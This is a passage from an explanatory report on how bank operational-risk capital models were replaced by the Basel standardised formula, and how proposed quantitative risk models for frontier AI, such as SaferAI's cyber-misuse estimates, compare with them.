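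| Prior (shape, rate) | Weight on the bank's record after ten years | Estimate if no event | Estimate if one event | One-in-1,000-year loss if no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 5 | 67% | 1 in 60 years | 1 in 12 years | €530 million |
| 1, 20 | 33% | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 15 years | €830 million |
| 5, 100 | 9% | 1 in 22 years | 1 in 18 years | €1,010 million |

All three rows start from the same best guess and use the same ten years of evidence, but the capital figure in the last row is nearly twice that in the first.

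A bank therefore needs a defensible way to set the weight. It can ask the expert for a range as well as a best guess. With several experts, it can infer their reliability from how much their estimates differ. That comparison works badly after a workshop, because people who have just reached agreement will give similar numbers and look more certain than they are. Insurance regulators sometimes set a minimum for the uncertainty of expert opinion. Shevchenko and Peters cite the example of the Swiss Solvency Test, Switzerland's capital regime for insurers.

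Even with better weights, the simple update can count the same evidence twice. It treats the expert's opinion and the bank's record as separate evidence. Shevchenko and Peters note that this makes sense if experts form their opinions regardless of the observed data. But 38 of the 42 surveyed banks used internal loss data as an input to their scenarios. If the head of the desk said "one in 20" partly because the last ten years had been quiet, updating on those ten years counts them twice and makes the estimate too low. The bank can avoid this by updating only on years after the workshop, but then it must wait a long time for the data to matter. The Basel Committee found in 2006 that many banks had not worked out how to avoid double counting.

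The same method works for severity, except that the weight on the data depends on the number of losses rather than the number of years. A bank that has never had a rogue trader has no such losses, so its estimate of their size remains the experts' estimate.

### Adjusting for the state of the controls

A bank's low losses over ten years are poor evidence about next year if it has just doubled its derivatives desk or cut its back office. Basel II's fourth input, business-environment and internal control factors, was supposed to pick up such changes before they led to losses. Environment factors include growth, staff turnover and new products, and control factors include audit findings and system downtime.

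Banks gathered this information mainly through audits and through self-assessments, in which each business rated its own risks and controls. Most also tracked key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence of risk. For the rogue trader, one indicator might be the number of trades that the other party has not confirmed, since a fictitious trade has no other party to confirm it.

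If that number doubled, the bank could take the change back to the workshop, where the experts might raise the frequency from one event in 20 years to one in 15. Or it could leave the model unchanged and add, say, 10% to the desk's capital using a scorecard, which converts a set of ratings into a percentage adjustment. Doing both would count the same weakness twice. The first approach was much more common. In the survey, 29 banks used control factors as an indirect input, for example to inform scenarios, while only three put them directly into the model and three adjusted the bank's total capital afterwards. Another seven adjusted only how they divided capital among their businesses.

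Banks found it difficult to decide how large the adjustment should be. A count of unconfirmed trades isn't measured in euros, so someone has to judge how much a doubling of the count adds to the risk. Basel II required banks to justify each factor and its weight, and to compare the results with actual losses over time. The Basel Committee found that banks still had trouble substantiating their figures. The comparison is also hard to make for rare events, because a trading desk will usually go ten years without a rogue trader whether its controls are excellent or poor.

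### Europe and the United States

Among banks that used scenarios directly, the median share of capital based on scenarios was 64% in Europe and 33% in North America. For internal losses, the medians were 36% in Europe and 50% in North America. One likely reason is that supervisors differed. Ames and colleagues describe European regulators as more willing to accept expert judgement. They say US regulators wanted models based on recorded losses and usually kept scenarios and control factors outside the model, fearing that banks would adjust them to lower their capital requirements.

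Supervisors' attitudes probably don't fully explain the regional pattern. The Basel Committee thought that differences in banks' loss experience might explain part of it. The share was highest in Japan, at 84%, and Japanese banks had far fewer recorded losses for their size than banks elsewhere. North American banks had more than most, so they had less need for hypothetical ones.

The American approach had a drawback. According to Ames and colleagues, banks there widely believed that supervisors would let scenarios and control factors raise the capital requirement but never lower it. A bank that made it harder for traders to hide positions could therefore expect no reduction until its loss record improved, and for an event expected once in 20 years, the record might not change at all. Ames and colleagues wanted supervisors to review these inputs thoroughly and then let them lower the requirement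 as well as raise it. They also thought the workshops were useful apart from the numbers, because people who imagined a fraud often found ways to prevent it.

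## Why did regulators withdraw the models, and what replaced them?

When the Basel Committee reopened its operational-risk rules in 2014, it planned to replace only the simple methods. Its *Proposals to improve the operational risk capital framework* (2014), published that October, would have merged the methods based on gross income into one new formula. The proposals would have kept the AMA, so a bank with an approved internal model could have continued to use it.

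Seventeen months later, on 4 March 2016, the Committee proposed to abolish the AMA as well and to set every bank's charge with a single formula, the standardised measurement approach (SMA). Banks and researchers had three months to comment, and many objected. In December 2017 the Committee adopted a revised formula under the name "standardised approach". The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* replaced all of Basel II's methods for calculating the charge and took effect internationally on 1 January 2023.

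### The official reasons

In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the page that opened the consultation, the Basel Committee said that a review of banks' modelling practices and the resulting capital figures had found two faults in the AMA. These were its "inherent complexity" and a lack of comparability, because banks modelled operational risk in so many different ways. The Committee said that together these faults had made risk-weighted assets more variable and "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios".

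Comparability matters because investors and supervisors judge a bank by its capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Suppose two banks each have €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets before operational risk is counted. If one bank's model adds €10 billion and the other's adds €25 billion, their ratios are 9.1% and 8%. An outsider can't tell whether the second bank has more operational risk or uses a model that gives higher estimates for the same risk.

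In a press release issued the same day, the Basel Committee (2016) said that operational-risk modelling was "unduly complex" for setting regulatory capital and that risk-weighted assets varied too much. It also said that the AMA had left some banks with too little capital, a reason missing from the consultation page.

Neither statement gives any figures from the review, so readers can't tell how much the models' results differed for similar banks, how many banks had too little capital, or how large the shortfalls were. The Committee may well have been right, since it had supervisory data that outsiders lacked. But in these statements it asked banks and the public to take its case against the models largely on trust.

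The statements also don't mention the explanation a statistician would probably give first, which is that a few years of losses can't reveal the size of a one-in-1,000-year loss. That explanation came from practitioners, including some who wanted to keep the models. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) wrote in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* that the 99.9% standard had practically guaranteed unstable results that nobody could compare, because banks did not have enough data to estimate it. In their account, this made the models complex, as banks kept adding conditions and selection rules in search of a usable number. All three worked for banks that stood to be affected (Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse), so their criticism of the AMA is more persuasive than their defence of it.

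The British Bankers' Association (2016), the UK banks' trade body, accepted that AMA results might vary too much for regulators and markets to make sense of, but it thought regulators had helped to cause the problem by preferring different approaches to modelling. The contrast described earlier between American and European treatment of scenarios supports this view. Peters and colleagues, who also wanted to keep the AMA, conceded that a bank could misuse a complicated model to reduce its capital. The Committee did not accuse banks of this in either of its two statements.

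Some of the reasons given by the Committee and by practitioners have much stronger evidence than others, and the lessons for AI depend on which of them led regulators to withdraw the models.

### A loss-distribution model fitted by the regulator

The replacement formula grew out of the Committee's own loss-distribution model, OpCar (short for operational risk capital-at-risk), which the Committee developed for the 2014 proposals. It wanted to find out which figure in a bank's accounts best predicted the capital the bank needed, so it first had to estimate the right amount of capital for many different banks.

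Peters and colleagues reconstruct the procedure:

1. For each bank, the Committee took the years 2005 to 2009 and collected the yearly number of losses above €10,000 and above €20,000, the total of the losses above €20,000, and the largest loss of each year.
2. It treated the whole bank as one risk cell, with a Poisson frequency and up to six versions of the severity curve. One was lognormal and three were variants of the Pareto distribution.
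3. It estimated the 99.9% quantile from each curve with the single-loss approximation, threw out fits that failed some rough plausibility checks, and averaged the rest.
4. It then looked for the best predictor of these capital figures among 20 candidate measures from the banks' balance sheets and income statements.

The Basel Committee chose the business indicator, which it described as statistically superior to gross income. The indicator measures a bank's volume of business, using most of the same items as gross income but combining them differently. The Committee also concluded that operational risk grows faster than a bank's size, so a large bank should hold capital equal to a higher percentage of the indicator than a small bank.

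Modelling therefore moved from the banks to the regulator. The Committee's model, OpCar, used the same 99.9% standard, the same shortcut for the quantile and some of the same curves as the banks' own models. It was much cruder, fitting one curve to both card fraud and lawsuits, which a bank using the AMA could model separately. But having one modeller for all banks removed the differences between modellers, and the Committee had no stake in a low estimate for any particular bank.

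Data remained scarce under central modelling. Of the 270 banks in the Committee's impact study, only 121 supplied loss data good enough to use. Peters and colleagues doubted that five years of summary figures could identify a severity curve. They simulated a bank with 1,000 losses a year and a known 99.9% quantile of about €459 million. They then cut its history into 200 blocks of five years and applied their version of the Committee's lognormal procedure to each. The estimates averaged €470 million with one way of solving the equations and €1.06 billion with another. When they widened the range of parameters searched, both averages rose into the trillions of euros.

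The real exercise can't have gone that badly, because the Committee discarded fits that did not converge, averaged several curves for each bank and then drew a line through the results for many banks. The wildest estimates would have dropped out or counted for little. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the estimates share. If five fairly typical years lead to estimates that are too low at most banks, the fitted line will be too low too, and every bank will have the same error. With internal models, some banks' errors would at least have differed from others'.

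### The 2016 formula and its critics

The business indicator has three parts: income from interest, leases and dividends; fees and other operating items; and the results of trading and other financial positions. The 2016 proposal applied a rate of 11% to the first €1 billion of a bank's indicator and a higher rate to each further band, up to 29% on anything above €30 billion. The total was the bank's business indicator component, or BIC.

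For banks with an indicator above €1 billion, the formula then adjusted this amount for the bank's own history. The loss component (LC) was seven times the bank's average annual losses over ten years, plus seven times the part of that average that came from losses above €10 million, plus five times the part that came from losses above €100 million. A loss of €5 million therefore counted seven times and a loss of €200 million counted 19 times. In millions of euros, the charge was

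$$110 + (\text{BIC} - 110)\,\ln\!\left(e - 1 + \frac{\text{LC}}{\text{BIC}}\right).$$

The first €110 million is the capital charge on the first €1 billion of the indicator, and losses did not affect that charge. If the loss component equals the BIC, the logarithm is 1 and the capital requirement equals the BIC.

The Committee expected the proposal to have a "relatively neutral impact" on capital at most banks. But when ORX (2016), the banks' loss-data consortium, asked 54 banks to calculate how much capital they would need, three-quarters needed more than under their current methods. The median increase was 33%, and the sample as a whole would need an extra €115 billion, or 55% more. The median increase was 63% at European banks but only 3% at American ones, whose existing requirements were already much higher, and the median requirement at the largest banks more than doubled. The banks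 supplied these figures themselves while lobbying against the proposal, but they had little room to make up numbers because the formula used published accounts and recorded losses.

ORX also found that the new indicator closely tracked gross income, which explained 96% of the variation in it across the sample between 2013 and 2015. There was no banking crisis in those years, and the two measures could diverge more when trading results are bad. Still, the finding suggests that in ordinary years the Committee had kept much the same proxy for risk and changed the percentages applied to it.

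Other critics found that the SMA charge could vary widely even if a bank's risks and business never changed. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for such banks. One was the bank in the earlier example, with ten fairly large losses a year and a 99.9% quantile of €1.87 billion. They gave it a business indicator of €14.7 billion, at which the SMA charge based on its long-run average losses would also be €1.87 billion. The charge still doubled at times, because a huge loss had entered the ten-year record. In further simulations, the charge could reach 1.4 times its long-run average at banks whose losses had lighter tails ($\sigma = 2$), and three or four times the average at banks whose losses had heavier tails ($\sigma$ of 2.5 or more).

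A single loss can double the example bank's capital charge with no change in its risk, but the loss would have to be nearly €3 billion. Under the bank's own loss distribution, a loss that large occurs about once in 2,000 years. A €500 million loss, expected about once in 150 years, would raise the charge by nearly a quarter. The more common effect is that two banks with identical risks could face noticeably different charges for a decade because one of them had been unlucky.

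Mignola and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, that the formula responded too little to risk. They compared the SMA charge with the true 99.9% quantile for hypothetical banks with known loss distributions. In one group, every bank had a business indicator of €20 billion and an expected loss component of €4.7 billion, so each would have faced the same charge of €4.3 billion. The true quantile was only about €1 billion where small losses dominated, about €3 billion with a more even mix, and €10 billion to €13 billion where very large losses dominated.

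Across all their examples, the banks with the most dangerous mix of losses had a 99.9% quantile about 33 times that of the banks with the safest mix, for the same average annual loss. The SMA charges of two such banks could differ by a factor of 1.5 at most. The SMA might cover a one-in-100-year loss at one bank and a one-in-a-million-year loss at another. The factor of 33 probably overstates the differences between real banks, since many of the most dangerous cases failed Mignola and colleagues' own plausibility test because they had too few losses for a bank of their size. But even the more ordinary cases, with quantiles of €1 billion and €3 billion, had the same charge despite their very different risks.

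They also compared the SMA with a simple internal model, using 134 plausible combinations of loss frequency and size. For each combination they repeatedly simulated ten years of losses, computed both charges, and found that the SMA charge varied considerably more. This result deserves less weight because they drew the losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution in the internal model, so the model always started with the right type of curve. A real bank has to choose the curve, and much of the disagreement between real models came from such choices.

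The complaints of Peters and Mignola are hard to satisfy together. A formula that takes account of rare, very large losses will jump whenever one occurs, but ignoring those losses means treating a bank prone to them like any other. Both groups proposed keeping internal models but restricting them. Peters and colleagues wanted every bank to use the 56 Basel cells, a Poisson frequency and one flexible family of severity curves, so that scenarios and control factors could still influence the result. Mignola and colleagues suggested a less extreme quantile, industry benchmarks and a narrower range of permitted methods. The Committee instead kept its formula and made it more stable.

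### The formula adopted in 2017

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the chapter of the rulebook now in force, has three rates instead of five. A bank pays 12% on the first €1 billion of its business indicator, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on the rest. The loss component is now simply 15 times average annual losses over the previous ten years, whatever the size of the individual losses. The capital requirement is

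$$\text{capital} = \text{BIC} \times \ln\!\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{\text{LC}}{\text{BIC}}\right)^{0.8}\right).$$

The logarithm is the internal loss multiplier. As before, it equals 1 when the loss component and the BIC are the same.

Take a bank with a business indicator of €10 billion and average operational losses of €150 million a year. Its BIC is 12% of €1 billion plus 15% of €9 billion, which comes to €1.47 billion. Its loss component is 15 times €150 million, or €2.25 billion. The ratio of the two is 1.53, which becomes 1.41 when raised to the power of 0.8, and so

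$$\ln(1.718 + 1.406) \approx 1.14.$$

The bank needs €1.47 billion × 1.14, or about €1.67 billion of capital, which adds €20.9 billion to its risk-weighted assets.

Because of the logarithm, the requirement rises proportionally less than losses do. If the bank's average losses doubled to €300 million a year, its capital would rise by 25%, to €2.10 billion. If it had no losses at all for ten years, the multiplier would fall to 0.54 and the requirement to about €800 million. The multiplier would be 1 if losses averaged €98 million a year. A single loss of €1 billion would add €100 million to the ten-year average and about €300 million to the requirement, apart from any effect on the business indicator. That addition would end all at once ten years later, when the loss left the record.

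Under the 2016 proposal, the same bank would have had to hold between €1.48 billion and €2.08 billion in capital, depending on how much of the €150 million a year came from very large losses. The adopted formula ignores that difference. This removes a defect that ORX had pointed out, that one extra euro could push a loss over the €10 million or €100 million threshold and change the loss component by as much as 10%. But it worsens the insensitivity that Mignola and colleagues criticised. The capital requirements of their safest and most dangerous banks could previously differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas banks with the same indicator and the same average losses must now hold the same amount.

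The adopted formula is modestly more stable than the 2016 proposal. At the example bank with the €14.7 billion indicator, a €1 billion loss would have raised the charge by about 44% from its long-run level under the proposal, compared with 37% under the adopted formula.

Large banks gained most from the lower rates:

| Business indicator | Charge before losses, 2016 proposal | Charge before losses, adopted formula |
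|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €110 million | €120 million |
| €10 billion | €1.74 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €40 billion | €9.24 billion | €6.27 billion |
| €70 billion | €17.94 billion | €11.67 billion |

The flatter scale also weakened banks' incentive to split up. Because the rates rise with size, a bank could lower its total charge by dividing into smaller banks. Peters and colleagues gave the example of a bank with an indicator of €32 billion, whose charge under the 2016 formula would have been 7% higher than the combined charge for its two halves as separate banks. With the same indicator and loss component, the adopted formula reduces that gap to about 1%.

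The new method also stops a rogue trader's losses from lowering the charge, as they could when it was based on gross income. The business indicator counts the absolute value of each year's trading result, so a loss raises it just as a profit would. Suppose a bank makes €300 million from trading in each of two years and then loses €900 million to a rogue trader. Averaged over the three years, trading would have reduced gross income by €100 million under the old method, but it adds €500 million to the business indicator.

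A bank needs ten years of good loss records to use the multiplier in full, though the rules accept five during the transition. If its records don't meet the standard, it must hold at least the full BIC, and the supervisor can demand more. Banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less hold capital equal to 12% of the indicator and normally leave their losses out of the calculation.

The Committee did not restore the forward-looking inputs, so the formula uses no scenarios, external losses or control factors. Mignola and colleagues imagine two similar banks that discover the same operational weakness. One spends heavily to fix it and the other does nothing, yet for years both hold about the same capital. An internal model could have reflected the difference, although American supervisors, at least, had been reluctant to allow this. Peters and colleagues feared a worse effect, that banks would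 try to keep losses out of their records by ignoring them or assigning them to another type of risk, because every recorded loss would raise the capital requirement for ten years.

Critics had also warned that the formula could become outdated. Peters and colleagues pointed out that the Committee had never recalibrated the simple Basel II methods after 2004, and ORX asked for regular reviews of the new formula. In August 2026 the Basel rulebook still had the rates of 12%, 15% and 18% that the Committee chose in 2017. Banks' own models needed regular updating, but the formula is part of an international agreement and changes only when the members agree.

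### Where the formula applies

The Committee left one large decision to national authorities. They may set the loss multiplier to 1 for every bank in their jurisdiction, in which case past losses have no direct effect on the charge. Banks must still collect and disclose their losses. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* records what different authorities have done:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses change the charge? |
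|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

In the EU, the bank in the worked example needs €1.47 billion in capital instead of €1.67 billion, or 14.7% of its business indicator. It would need the same amount whether it had lost nothing or several billion over ten years, except where those losses also entered the indicator. The simplest method in Basel II required 15% of gross income, so after two decades of increasingly elaborate measurement, a European bank of this size must hold a similar percentage of a similar quantity. Switching off the multiplier also removes most of the reason to hide losses.

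ORX summarises why the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, chose to ignore past losses. The PRA argued that operational losses have an unusually heavy-tailed distribution and that there are few data. One rare disaster is generally a poor guide to the next, because such events have little in common, and losses from nearly ten years ago may come from a business the bank no longer runs. The PRA also objected that the logarithm responds slowly to very large losses, and it preferred to deal with those losses through supervisory review under Pillar 2, where models can still play a part. These objections resemble the practitioners' objections to the AMA much more than the Committee's. The PRA raised them against a formula that uses only an average of past losses, which is far easier to estimate from the same records than the 99.9% quantile.

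The United States has not finished replacing the AMA. Regulators proposed a new rule in July 2023, and in September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would have dropped the adjustment for past losses. Neither became final. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies started again with a new proposal. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains that the largest banks, broadly those with at least $700 billion in assets, must currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways, and that the proposal would replace both with a single calculation using standardised methods. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) lists the removal of internal models for operational risk among the changes.

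Smaller banks could choose whether to adopt the new regime. This would let some foreign banks' American operations avoid the operational-risk charge (Clancy, 2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*). The proposal also set no compliance date (Bautzer and Wilkes, May 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that she expected it to vote on the final rule by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Until a final rule takes effect, operational-risk models remain part of the capital rules for the largest American banks, nine years after the Basel Committee decided to abolish them.

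## How do the proposed risk models for frontier AI work?

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds rather than estimating risk the way banks did. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company promises to add certain safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that companies had set for cyberattacks. Microsoft's referred to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and Google's to "sufficient uplift". Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or damage that comes from using AI. The start-up Magic's threshold, one of the few with a number, included a tenfold fall in the cost of discovering new software vulnerabilities.

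A capability threshold does not specify how much harm would follow from reaching it, or how much safeguards would reduce that harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggested setting a limit on risk first, then using a risk model to find the capability level at which an AI system without safeguards would exceed that limit. This requires a way to turn test results into estimates of harm. The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, a French research organisation.

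### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

SaferAI's method has six steps, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe in full.

Modellers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, too many to model, so the team favours those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.

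Take an invented scenario in which criminal groups break into the networks of mid-sized manufacturers and demand a ransom. The second step breaks it into four parameters:

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The modeller usually has to break down the chance of success further. If a group must get into the network, take control of it and disable the backups, the modeller multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages worked. If the group can try two independent ways into the network, with chances of 30% and 20%, it gets in unless both fail, so its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one way would alert the defenders, the group has to pick one, and its chance is at most 30%.

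Third, the modeller estimates the risk without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. Say there are 50 groups, each makes four attempts a year, and the three stages succeed 40%, 25% and 20% of the time, or 2% overall. Experts think the damage is most likely $5 million, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million. SaferAI uses a PERT distribution for such quantities, a smooth hump between two end points, whose mean is

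$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 5 + 20}{6} \approx 6.83.$$

The expected harm is then 50 × 4 × 0.02 × $6.83 million, or about $27 million a year.

The fourth step is to pick key risk indicators, which are measurable evidence of what an AI system can do. These could include incident reports or uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. SaferAI chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. It looked for benchmarks that the best models had not yet mastered and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty.

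In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the parameters. For example, they estimate the criminals' chance of getting into the network with full access to an AI system, given the hardest task that the system can reliably solve. Each expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their estimates. After that, choosing the parameters for a new AI model requires only its benchmark score.

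Suppose a new model's score implies 80 groups making six attempts each, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% at the three stages, or 5% overall. If the damage per attack stays the same, the expected harm is 80 × 6 × 0.05 × $6.83 million, or about $164 million a year. That is six times the figure without AI, because there are 1.6 times as many groups, they attack 1.5 times as often and they succeed 2.5 times as often. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the higher chance of success accounts for about half of the increase. SaferAI divides the increase this way to see which parameter matters most.

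The last step accounts for uncertainty. A computer takes one expert at a time, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. If an expert were unsure of each of the four parameters by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about four, so the $164 million would become a range from roughly $40 million to $660 million.

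### The cyber study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. It gives the most detail on ransomware attacks on companies with about 75 to 250 employees.

Nobody publishes a count of the groups that carry out such attacks, so the team estimated it. It began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use other people's ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. It assumed that 200 of these were groups of around ten people, that 40% of the groups targeted companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder broke in through a software vulnerability. This leaves about ten groups, plausibly between one and 40. Each makes an estimated 200 attempts a year,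 with a 6.4% chance of technical success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. Multiplying the number of groups, attempts per group, chance of success and cost per attack gives $102 million a year without AI.

The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities in real software and has no reliable ranking, so the researchers had a language model produce one.

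The team had to improvise a way to convert a score into a "hardest task". In the best BountyBench result it had, a system found five of 47 vulnerabilities, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest vulnerabilities and nothing harder. The system had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three harder ones.

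| | Without AI | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Average cost per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The figures in the two AI columns, like the baseline, are the product of the most likely values that Murray and colleagues report for each parameter and stage. In their full simulation, the middle 90% of results spans $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for the AI of autumn 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion for AI that solves the hardest tasks. Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so the last column is probably closer to the present.

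Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, produced the values in those columns by simulating five invented cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also estimated this scenario and expected much larger increases, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. For the other eight scenarios, the team had estimates only from the simulated experts, which one person checked for implausible values.

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose most for amateur phishing, because AI already helps attackers write personalized emails and research victims. No single parameter explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

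In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the estimated risk while providing little evidence about AI's effect. In the invented example, suppose an expert keeps $5 million as the most likely damage but narrows the range from $1–20 million to $3–7 million. The mean falls from $6.83 million to $5 million, so the estimated risk drops by 27% although the best guess hasn't changed.

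Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. A member of the team said in the discussion of SaferAI's post about the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some experts had objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the stage of the attack they had to estimate.

Better indicators are starting to appear. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a human uplift study at the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. At Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts to study how attackers use AI. They sorted the attackers' methods with MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that the cyber study also uses for its stages. In 2025, the SaferAI team had considered AI incident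 reports too scarce for this kind of analysis.

### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors leading to it. The network would combine many kinds of evidence, update as new evidence arrives, and show whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Their case study is phishing, where the evidence includes how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise and automate them, and how good the countermeasures are. SaferAI also stores its parameters in a Bayesian network, but fills it from benchmark scores and mainly uses it to calculate expected harm.

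An invented example shows the updating. A developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can run a convincing phishing campaign without human help. If it can, the developer puts the chance of an intolerable rise in fraud at 40%, and otherwise at 10%. The overall chance is

$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 19\%.$$

The developer then runs a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time, and its model passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model has the capability is now 0.27/0.41, or 66%, which brings the chance of the rise in fraud to 30%. If the threshold is 25%, the model has crossed it. Suppose email providers then introduce better filters, which cut the chance of harm from a capable model from 40% to 25%. The estimate falls to 20%, back below the threshold, although the AI model has not changed. A threshold based only on capability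 would not reflect this change in risk.

The network needs many numbers, though. Ten yes-or-no causes can combine in 1,024 ways, and in general someone must supply a probability of the outcome for each combination. SaferAI limits the number of questions by tying each parameter to a single benchmark, which means ignoring everything else it knows about the AI model.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities make sense for events with little or no history. They ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that each span about a factor of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a "risk report card".

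The assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse causes the harm. Suppose these are 90%, 10% and 2%. The product is 0.18%, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A true figure five times as high would still be in that band, but one half as high would be in the band below, so even with bands this wide, an estimate near an edge can fall in the wrong one.

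This design covers more risks than SaferAI's. Assessors start from a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm, including harm that spreads through society without an attacker. But the estimates are coarser. Two systems in the same band may differ tenfold in risk. A band that wide would be useless for setting a capital charge but might be precise enough for deciding whether to investigate further.

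### How do they compare with the banks' models?

SaferAI's method is the closest relative of the banks' loss-distribution approach.

| Part | Bank's AMA model | SaferAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Average number of losses a year | Attackers × attempts × chance of success |
| Severity | Heavy-tailed curve for the size of each loss | Expert range for average damage |
| Simulation | Draws many possible years | Draws many possible parameter values |
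| Main result | Loss exceeded in one year in 1,000 | Average annual harm, with a range |
| Scenarios | One of four inputs | The basis of the whole model |
| Indirect evidence | Control factors, usually outside the model | Benchmark scores, inside the model |

The frequency part of the model is similar to a bank's. In the invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, which gives an average of four successful attacks a year. This average corresponds to $\lambda$ in a bank's Poisson distribution, but it is split into the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success. The split is useful because AI could attract new attackers without making existing ones any better, and an expert can consider the two effects separately.

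The simulations differ much more. A bank's standard simulation treated the parameters as known and drew thousands of good and bad years. SaferAI's treats the parameters as unknown and calculates the average harm for each set of values, without simulating individual years. Its range therefore leaves out the variation from year to year. If successful attacks followed a Poisson process with a true average of four a year, about one year in 20 would still have eight or more. The top of SaferAI's range is a pessimistic estimate of the harm in an average year, so it is not directly comparable to a bank's 99.9% quantile, which estimated the loss in a terrible year. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would include both kinds of uncertainty, but they did not use it because they wanted to keep the method simple.

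The severity parts differ for a related reason. A bank fitted a curve to individual losses because a single huge loss could determine the result. SaferAI's PERT distribution has a fixed maximum and describes what experts believe about the average loss, and the method doesn't model extreme losses separately. If a modeller used the example's PERT distribution for individual losses in a bank's simulation, the one-in-1,000 year would cost about $90 million, just over three times the average year. For the bank with ten lognormal losses a year, the multiple was about 50.

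Researchers can ask experts about extremes directly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts about an AI capability that would help attackers build self-spreading malware. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high if attackers could easily get the capability.

The AI models rely more on scenarios than the banks' models did. Banks combined scenarios with recorded losses, but SaferAI's model consists only of scenarios. Banks also had to model all their operational risk, whereas SaferAI's nine scenarios were selected from a much larger set, so adding up their results wouldn't give the total harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

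Key risk indicators resemble the AMA's control factors, since both are indirect evidence that someone has to convert into a change in risk. Few banks put control factors directly into their models, but SaferAI starts its calculation with its indicators, so its whole estimate of uplift depends on that conversion.

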